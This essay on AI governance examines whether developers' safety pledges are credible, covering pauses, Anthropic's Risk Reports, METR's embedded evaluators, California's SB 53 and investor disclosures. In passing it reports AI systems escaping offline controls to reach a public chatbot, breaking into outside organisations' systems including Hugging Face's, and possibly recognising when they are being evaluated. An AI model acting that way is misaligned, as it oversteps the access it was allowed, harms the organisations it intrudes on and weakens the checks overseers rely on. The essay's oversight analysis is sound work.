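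The September pause followed another failure. On September 20 a model in training got around the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this was such an alert, the run continued for about two hours too long. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added more safeguards, a much broader response than in August. OpenAI was willing to pause again soon after the first time, but the first pause had not fixed the problem.

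A pause is also evidence about how careful the developer was beforehand. Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. A developer with better safeguards would need fewer emergency pauses, so outsiders can't rank the two companies by how often they stop. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, which makes its confidence harder to accept without checking.

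Helen Toner, a co-author of *Decoding Intentions* and a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. In her view, the important thing is that developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. That is a sensible test of whether a pause made people safer at the time, but the motive matters more for predicting what OpenAI will do when a model looks dangerous but hasn't yet broken into anything.

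### Amodei's defence

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He admits many mistakes but thinks the record supports his "Race to the Top" strategy, in which Anthropic stays at the front and behaves responsibly to put pressure on other companies to do the same. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices.

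If this works, it is a real benefit and answers part of Calvin's criticism, because a company has to buy computing power to stay at the frontier. But it also means that the staff a responsible practice attracts can make up for what the company gave up. The better the strategy works, the less the company sacrifices with each practice, and the weaker the practice is as evidence of sincerity. thezvi adds that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them.

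thezvi's verdict is mixed. He agrees that the actions on Amodei's list cost Anthropic a lot and doesn't think any of them was a cynical scheme. But he says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its hand in ways the public can't see. This is probably the fairest reading of the record. It also means that outsiders should give Anthropic less credit than the list suggests, because they don't know which of the actions were forced.

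Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how the company would find this out, or why it would then stop. Nothing on Amodei's October list tests the promise, because every item is compatible with training more capable models as fast as possible, and even the Mythos delay held back sales rather than research.

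### Other subjects and higher stakes

A developer can be strict about one danger and relaxed about another. Anthropic refused the defence department's terms and dropped its pause commitment in the same month. The refusal is good evidence of how Anthropic will treat military customers, but it was a poor guide to whether the company would keep an expensive promise to pause. The best evidence of whether it would slow down its own research is whether it has done so before.

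Sacrifices also become weaker evidence as a company grows. A developer that turns down $200 million shows that it values its principle at least that much, but not that it would turn down $10 billion. Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot until a competitor had released something similar, which *Decoding Intentions* counted as a costly signal. Amodei now says Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But few people in 2022 foresaw how valuable that lead would be, so Anthropic probably thought it was giving up much less than it did.

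Tech Trenches traces the pause commitment the same way. Anthropic made it when investors valued the company at about $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion in September 2025, and dropped it at $380 billion. Tech Trenches doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change, but making the promise at $4 billion didn't test what the same people would do with nearly a hundred times as much at stake.

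The six-week training delay that Amodei announced in November 2026 is more relevant on both counts. It slows the development of a new model, and Anthropic was by then worth more than $1 trillion. The company's shares had also just fallen below their listing-day price, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), so its executives had reason to avoid announcements that might alarm investors. But Anthropic was still waiting for some of the computing power it had agreed to rent from SpaceXAI, and expected to have all of it in December. If the new model needed that computing power, part of the delay would have happened anyway.

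## Risk reports and outside inspectors

A costly delay shows that a developer took a danger seriously, but not whether it judged the danger correctly. To assess its judgment, outsiders depend on what the developer writes about its own models and on whether anyone independent can check it. Anthropic has published the most detailed rules for such reporting and checking, which center on the Risk Reports it introduced with version 3.0 of the RSP.

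### How a Risk Report gets written and checked

Anthropic's own specialists assess the models and draft the report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and decide whether the company's plans can go ahead. After that, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the policy calls for a full outside review, the reviewers receive the report within about a week of the board and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to have the review finished before the board sees the report, but doesn't yet require this. For now, a reviewer who finds a serious mistake will probably find it after the company has made its decision.

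In a full review, Anthropic can withhold text from the reviewers only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not because the text is sensitive. It can remove much more from the public version, including trade secrets, training methods, personal details and anything that might help someone cause harm. The reviewers assess whether those deletions were reasonable and whether any are relevant to their disagreements with Anthropic. They can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

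Anthropic changed several of these rules between February and July 2026:

| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who criticises the draft | Separate internal reviewers | Anthropic staff, not necessarily separate from the authors |
| Who approves the report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same |
| Who sees the full text | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |
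| Who picks outside reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board and the trust | Anthropic, with the trust's approval |
| What triggers a full outside review | A "highly capable" model and a heavily redacted report | The same, or a request from the trust |
| Disclosure of deletions | Not required | Required for each deletion |

The trust gained its two powers in April 2026, in version 3.2. The power to approve reviewers matters because a company that picks its own reviewer can look for an agreeable one, as Gujarat's polluting plants could. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they have less reason to want an agreeable reviewer. But Anthropic still proposes the names, so the trust can only accept or reject them.

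The trust's power to request an outside review fills a larger gap. Anthropic's original version 3.0 required a review only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, and Williams and Freund call "highly capable" a very high bar. Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it, so Anthropic could have published its reports on that model without any outside review. The trust can now request one at any time. It can also request a private review, in which case the public might never learn the findings. The trustees would still know them and could act on them, since they generally elect most of the board.

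The written requirement for internal criticism has become weaker. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised feedback from "separate internal reviewers", but under version 3.4 it only has to seek comprehensive internal feedback, which could come from people close to the authors. In the changelog, Anthropic mentions a change in how it uses internal feedback, but not that the reviewers no longer have to be separate.

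The policy doesn't settle who pays an outside reviewer. It rules out organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic, and people with a relative, partner or housemate there. It also warns against teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. METR has done most of the published reviews. According to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR therefore has no fee to lose, but it could lose the access it needs for these assessments. This puts it under some pressure, though less than Gujarat's auditors were under.

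After a bad review, the executives who approved the report can carry on as planned unless a trustee, employee, customer or lawmaker reads the review and is able and willing to make them change course.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document covering the company's models up to July 15, on August 14, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considers its most serious disclosure to be the one about the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

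For eleven months after Anthropic introduced these classifiers, until April 2026, they did not screen any exchanges on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so a dangerous exchange left no warning to review. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. The company also thought that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

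Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. Constantin reports that it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and that Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers to find weaknesses.

Finding 62 transcripts in 133 million exchanges is reassuring only if the search missed few dangerous ones. It might have missed someone who split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. If all 62 were truly dangerous and the search caught 95% of dangerous transcripts, the real total would be about 65. If it caught only 20%, the total would be about 310. An outside team could measure the share it catches by hiding known dangerous transcripts among ordinary ones and counting how many the model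 flags.

The filters were still off in February, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report. In August, it revised its February judgement about known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report for security specialists. So in February, Anthropic evidently believed that the safeguards it described were working everywhere. A reviewer who read the full, unredacted version would probably have believed it too, because finding the problem required looking at the traffic.

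Anthropic appears to have unintentionally broken its own rules. Since October 2024, its policy had allowed trusted users to work with fewer filters if the company controlled who had access and monitored what they did, but the vetting was often poor and there was no logging. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping its biology filters strict, which is still evidence that it cared about the danger, but for eleven months the filters protected the public less than the company thought.

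Anthropic's other changes in August were less dramatic. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models now score near the top of its best tests, so the tests can no longer be used to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

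Anthropic also revealed an internal system called Model 2, which it has no plans to release. The model is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Customers can't buy or test Model 2, so they might not have known it existed without the report. This disclosure is one of the things outsiders got from version 3.0 in exchange for losing the pause commitment.

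### What a confession is worth

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first and was wrong. He had expected Anthropic to have made mistakes at least as bad as these, but not to tell the public about all of them. He calls the report a moderately positive sign, provided that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst.

He describes the disclosures as voluntary, which is true of some of them. But the RSP requires Anthropic to report any noteworthy departure from the safeguards in its previous Risk Report, and eleven months without filters is surely noteworthy. Anthropic kept this awkward promise even though it could easily have broken it, since it decides what counts as noteworthy and an outsider could hardly have caught the omission.

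Secrecy would have carried some risk too, since the problem involved many vendors and a number of employees must have known about the investigation. Suppose a candid developer would disclose such a failure 90% of the time, and one that hides what it can would do so 30% of the time, for fear of a leak. An outsider who was 50% confident that the developer was candid should then be 75% confident. (These figures are invented.)

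That is a judgement about the developer's character, and it leaves open how many other failures exist. Anthropic's account of its models breaking into other organisations' systems leaves the same question open. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lawmakers complained that Anthropic had not fully answered what period, models and kinds of test those runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents. The answers matter because if the 141,006 runs were a random half of all the relevant ones, the other half would probably contain about three more incidents.

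Inspectors could estimate how many safety failures remain unknown by using the method biologists use to count the fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch are marked. Suppose Anthropic lists ten failures, and inspectors who haven't seen the list find six, three of which are on it. The inspectors found three of Anthropic's ten, or 30%. If they also found about 30% of all failures, the total is about 20. The two lists cover 13 different failures, so about seven are still unknown to both.

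If all six had been on Anthropic's list, the estimated total would be ten, and the list would look complete. The estimate is too low if both sides search in the same places, which they probably would to some extent, since some failures are easier to find than others. The method also requires inspectors who can search for themselves, and until October 2026 most outside reviewers of Anthropic's reports worked mainly from what the company gave them.

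### Reviewing the developer's argument

METR's first review of this kind came before version 3.0. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed with the assessment but pointed out that it had only examined Anthropic's case and had not built its own from scratch.

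METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear, although more analysis would have improved it in places. METR published separate reviews of the February version and of a version Anthropic sent it on March 3, so anyone can compare the two reviews to see what changed. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the March 3 version.

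METR's next review, in May, was more critical. METR (2026) examined the part of the first Risk Report on automated research and found that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion about how low the risk was. Readers should therefore have put less weight on Anthropic's rating than its wording suggested, though the finding is not evidence that the risk was high.

METR again published an updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It relied partly on evidence that the public can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark where its conclusions depend on such evidence.

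The reviews therefore led Anthropic to improve its reports, or at least to plan improvements, which is more than most voluntary schemes achieve. But they came late: METR published the May review ten weeks after the Risk Report, and a month after Anthropic had given selected partners access to a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview. A customer or official who waited for METR's opinion of Claude Opus 4.6 would have received it when Mythos was the more urgent concern.

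### METR moves in

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, embedded evaluators study the material inside the company and publish their evidence and conclusions.

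The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Without customer data, METR will struggle to check how often paying users get past the filters. The contractors' 133 million exchanges might not count as customer data, so METR could perhaps have found that problem.

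Six people are very few to inspect a company with about 5,300 employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that the six "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, who draw on decades of established practice.

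He is right that METR will miss things, but it can be useful without checking everything. If METR checked a random 5% of safety decisions and 20 of them were faulty, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. Staff who can't predict which decisions METR will check also have a reason to be careful with all of them, just as the random back-checks in Gujarat gave auditors a reason to be honest. The method is weaker against a single disastrous mistake, because METR would have only a 5% chance of checking that decision.

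Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified, without revealing what was removed. These terms were evidently hard to negotiate. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

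METR had published its own proposals the day before the announcement. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about the limits of an evaluator's access. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promised that its report would openly describe the limits of its own access.

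### When the evidence is the secret

METR kept that promise on November 5, when it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table shows which important evidence METR could discuss and which it couldn't.

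Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because detailed evidence that AI has sped up research may also show how to speed it up, and publishing it could intensify the race. But the deletions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. A developer worried about the race and one worried about its profits would both have removed this evidence, so readers can infer little about Anthropic's motives from the deletions.

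They do show that "narrow" categories can cover a lot. If the most informative facts about a danger are also trade secrets, withholding even a short list of subjects can remove most of the evidence from a report.

Readers who trust METR's judgement can still learn something from its conclusion without seeing the evidence. Suppose METR reports a low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low and 20% of the time when it is high. A report of low risk should then multiply a reader's odds that the risk is low by 4.5. But the public can no longer check whether those percentages are right or catch a mistake in a particular case.

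This matters more because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure about it. Another expert might well have interpreted it differently. A second evaluator could examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish its own conclusion. If the two evaluators agreed without consulting each other, readers would have much better reason to believe them than if they had only METR's conclusion.

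### Evaluators with less freedom

Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one at the highest level. Evaluators at the middle level will receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's permission, subject to deletions. Those at the lowest level will carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

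SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level. It published a trial review of the first Risk Report and is now reviewing the August report's most troubling chapter, which covers chemical and biological weapons and includes the failure of the contractor filters. According to Infobae, Anthropic says an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence, enough access, and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio does not have the last of these.

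Careless publication about biology could help an attacker, so some control is reasonable. But Anthropic could get that control by moving SecureBio to the middle level, where the company could remove dangerous details but not block the whole review. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. Until then, a favourable review from SecureBio will be weaker evidence than one from METR, because readers can't be sure that an unfavourable one would have been published.

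Anthropic is also in the early stages of working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test models and try to break their safeguards. Consultancies sell many services, so outsiders should ask how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic before relying on Faculty's findings. Anthropic is in early talks with other evaluators, including Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into in July.

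Anthropic chose all these evaluators itself, a practice that CNA notes has worried experts. The trust has the power to approve reviewers of Risk Reports, but the RSP gives it no say over who works inside the company. The current RSP also predates METR's new access and does not mention it, so Anthropic could end the arrangement without breaking the policy, though it would have to explain why after promising the access so publicly.

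### Goals that Anthropic marks itself

No outsider has to approve Anthropic's grades on its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company sets the goals, decides whether it has met them, and reports the result to its staff, its board, the trust and the public. As of its last update in May, Anthropic's policy page listed only two goals as met, both by early April, and none as missed. One of the two was an internal report, which the public can't read.

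Some of the remaining plans are more demanding. Anthropic wants its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The goal is useful because it compares Anthropic's staff with real competitors. But Anthropic sets the prizes, and if it halved them and the best outsiders stopped taking part, its staff could win without improving. A grader would need to know how many people took part, how long they spent, what they could earn and what each side found.

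Another plan is to keep complete logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. That might have exposed the contractor failure much sooner, since the faulty setting had turned off the logging. An inspector could test such a system by quietly switching off a safeguard and timing how long Anthropic took to notice.

Anthropic promises outside review of its progress on these plans only once a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research. But it keeps old versions of the Roadmap online, so anyone can check whether it has made a goal easier. METR's staff are now close enough to the work that they could grade some of the goals before a model reaches that threshold, at Anthropic's request or on their own initiative.

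### What the other developers offer

OpenAI has promised to give outside evaluators similar access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Punto Informatico also reports that OpenAI will let third parties evaluate its models. OpenAI does not appear to have published terms as detailed as Anthropic's, so outsiders don't yet know how many evaluators it will admit or what it can stop them from publishing. It has already let outsiders examine one serious failure, the Hugging Face break-in. In August METR published a brief independent investigation of it, including how the agents had reasoned and worked together.

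Google, Meta and xAI have offered less in public. All three signed the White House accord in September, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. They could meet that pledge with six people who see almost everything, or with a consultant who spends a week reading documents the company chose.

Besides making the pledge, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a METR trial that covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might operate without their developers' permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. That is a better result than Anthropic's deletions allowed in November, though on a different subject. METR did not name xAI among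 the participants, although xAI has given it access and free use of models for other work.

The trial also let METR assess four competitors in the same month by the same method. A single developer's report can't show whether its safeguards are unusually weak or typical of the industry. If METR repeated the exercise with the same access to other developers that it now has at Anthropic, it could check whether they had also left filters off for their contractors.

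## Statements that carry legal penalties

METR can tell the public that Anthropic has misjudged a danger, but it can't penalize the company for a false statement. A court can, if the law bans such statements. Legal penalties fall mainly on developers that mislead people, whereas a delay or a strict filter also costs honest developers money.

In the earlier example, a developer called a change beneficial almost as often when it wasn't as when it was, so the claim moved an outsider's belief only from 50% to 51%. Suppose that a false claim now risks a heavy penalty. Developers with harmful changes make the claim only 30% of the time. Some with good changes also keep quiet, because their lawyers worry about being wrong, so they make it 85% of the time. The likelihood ratio rises to 2.8, and the same claim now moves the outsider from 50% to 74%. (These figures are invented.)

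If a lie earns $100 million and the developer has a one in five chance of being penalized for it, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter a developer that cares only about money. The statement also has to be specific enough for a court to find it false. A developer can say "We take safety seriously" however large the fine is, because the claim is too vague to be proven false.

### California's law

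Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A developer is large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law covers risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are much lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

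The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessments and the danger from models used internally, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer can meet the requirement on outside assessments by promising to use outside testers "where appropriate", which is a promise it can hardly break. If it instead promises six weeks of outside testing before every launch, it breaks the law by stopping after five. The duty to comply therefore makes precise pledges more believable, but it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to remove them.

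The fine for a violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Avoiding the six-week delay in the earlier example was worth $770 million, so the state would have to prove 770 violations, and win the maximum fine for each, to cancel the gain. A lawsuit would probably hurt a developer more than the fine, because it could make internal documents public. Developers can redact what they publish but must keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators can request it.

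### Does a justification need evidence?

A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a "justification" within 30 days. The California Legislature did not define "justification" or require it to include test results, a risk estimate or an outside opinion, so an unsupported assertion appears to be enough. The reason doesn't have to concern safety, so a developer could apparently write that the old rule was reducing its sales. The Legislature was much more specific about the report that must accompany a new model, which has to summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved.

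The law's ban on misleading statements gives readers more reason to trust a specific factual justification than a statement of belief. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about its compliance with its framework. Suppose a developer removes a filter and writes, "We believe our new approach is safer." To win a case, the attorney general would probably have to show that the company did not believe this or had no reasonable basis for it. If the developer instead writes that in 2,000 test attacks the filter stopped nothing that its other safeguards missed, and it never ran the test, it has plainly broken the law.

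The second justification is much better evidence because it gives figures, but the law lets a developer choose the vaguer first one. Outsiders should be a little suspicious of a developer that had the figures and left them out, unless publishing them would help an attacker.

The 30-day limit also lets a developer act on a change to its framework before explaining it. It could loosen the framework on June 1, launch a model on June 10 and publish its reasons on July 1. An attentive reader might notice sooner, because the report on the new model is due by launch day and must describe the steps the developer took to follow its framework. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point, requiring the company to publish changes by the day they take effect.

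A false statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. For example, Anthropic overlooked the missing filters on its contractor platforms in its first Risk Report. If the attorney general considered that error material, a case would probably depend on whether it was reasonable for Anthropic to believe the filters were working when the logs that might have exposed the problem were also off.

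Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury, and deception by a model that seriously raises catastrophic risk. A missing filter that nobody is known to have exploited may not qualify, so Anthropic's own policy probably did more than the state's incident rules to reveal that failure.

### Employees who know more than outsiders

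A ban on false statements has little effect if nobody who knows the truth can safely report a violation. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to prove it. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not reports to a newspaper.

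If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them.

These rules make a cover-up riskier, but the public may still learn little. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the attorney general will publish an annual summary that combines the reports and omits names, so readers may learn that employees complained but not which developer they complained about.

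### Anthropic's two frameworks

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it welcomed monetary penalties tied to the commitments in developers' frameworks, and cited its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as an existing practice that the law would formalise. But it then wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Williams and Freund say it published to meet its statutory obligations. Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary.

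| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Voluntary policy | Compliance with the law |
| Main dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated AI research | Cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage, loss of control |
| If Anthropic breaks it | Apparently no fine for the breach itself | Up to $1 million per violation |
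| If Anthropic changes it | Its own promise to publish by the day the change takes effect | Legal duty to publish the change and a justification within 30 days |

The compliance framework covers more dangers than the RSP. Anthropic says that much of the framework grew out of practices it had followed for years, and that the framework explains how the company evaluates models in tiers, protects their weights and responds to incidents. But the most important change in Anthropic's record, the removal of the pause commitment, was made to the RSP. SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks by then, and it apparently didn't require Anthropic to justify that change. Anthropic still published a far longer explanation than the law would have required.

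SB 53 can still apply to some of what Anthropic says about the RSP. If the company falsely claimed to be following the policy, that could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general might also argue that the RSP is a framework under the law, because the law defines one broadly as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Until a court accepts that argument, outsiders should assume that Anthropic can break or rewrite the RSP without being fined, provided it is honest about doing so.

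A reasonable case for having two documents is that a prudent company would set fewer ambitious goals if each one carried a fine. According to thezvi, Amodei defends the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. The framework can also be lawful even if, as Nathan Calvin complains, it sets no binding rules for models used only inside the company. SB 53 requires Anthropic to describe how it manages internal risks and to send the state regular summaries of any assessments, which outsiders can't read, but it does not specify when the company must stop using a model.

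Readers could easily confuse Anthropic's RSP with its compliance framework. In July 2026 Anthropic listed both on a page about its voluntary commitments. An outsider can compare the texts to find the promises that appear only in the RSP, which are the ones Anthropic has not clearly made enforceable. The same comparison would be useful for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework.

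### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is still very little for companies of this size.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit could catch a broken promise that a published framework would not reveal, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that the audit's value will depend heavily on who picks and pays the auditor.

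The European Union has the largest penalties. Williams and Freund note that its code of practice spells out what the EU's AI Act requires of these developers. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and developers can show compliance by following the code. Signatories must record how and why they changed a framework and give the EU's AI Office the updated text within five business days. Like California, the EU requires reasons without specifying how much evidence must support them, but the AI Office sees the full text quickly and can ask questions.

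The EU can fine a developer for, among other things, giving its AI Office misleading information. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue was about $138 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A developer therefore risks a far larger fine for a misleading statement to the AI Office than for the same statement in California.

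### What Anthropic tells investors

Liability under securities law can be larger still. People who buy shares in a US offering can sue if the registration statement was materially untrue or misleading, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83. If such a statement caused the price to fall to $73, investors could claim up to about $9.8 billion.

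This gives Anthropic a strong reason not to understate dangers to investors, but a much weaker reason not to overstate them. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "there can be no assurance" its efforts to reduce catastrophic risk will succeed. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also told investors its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Lawyers would recommend such warnings to any developer, careful or careless, so the warnings give outsiders little evidence of which kind Anthropic is.

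*The State of AI* argues that candour in a prospectus is risky for a company, because hostile lawyers and politicians can quote it. This argument is more convincing when the admissions are specific. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic conceded in a draft of its prospectus that its models may be aware of being evaluated and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. That admission gives outsiders a reason to be cautious when Anthropic reports a reassuring test result.

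NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its safeguards might be "inadvertently disabled", which had already happened to its contractor filters. US appeals courts have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for presenting a data problem as only a possibility after it had occurred. Anthropic is in a better position because its failure was already public when it filed, but the example shows why readers shouldn't assume that a risk described as possible hasn't already occurred.

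Anthropic promises investors less restraint than its public statements suggest. When a departing researcher accused it of racing towards superintelligence in September 2026, the company pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out when to slow development, but it does so only for highly capable models in certain competitive situations. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In November, Amodei told the public that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small", which is far more confident than anything in the warnings to investors.

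thezvi also thinks the company played down to investors how much it would pay for safety. The six-week training delay supports him, since Anthropic announced it on its own less than two weeks after listing. So the prospectus may be a poor guide to what Anthropic will do even when it is a good guide to what Anthropic is willing to be sued over.

The draft contained no figure for the cost of safety. Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and said that its returns were unclear and that it competes with computing power and staff for limited funds. Elsewhere, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. One week chosen by the company is weak evidence about a year. An audited annual figure, with a stable definition of safety work, would let outsiders see whether spending rose or fell after Anthropic loosened a pledge. The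 New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic did warn that it might discover a dangerous ability after release and have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense".

Investors would have trouble using the prospectus to hold Anthropic to a particular pledge. The company told them its governance might lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. That disclosure makes it harder for shareholders to complain if Anthropic becomes stricter about safety. But Anthropic also said it could not assure them that it would achieve its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit.

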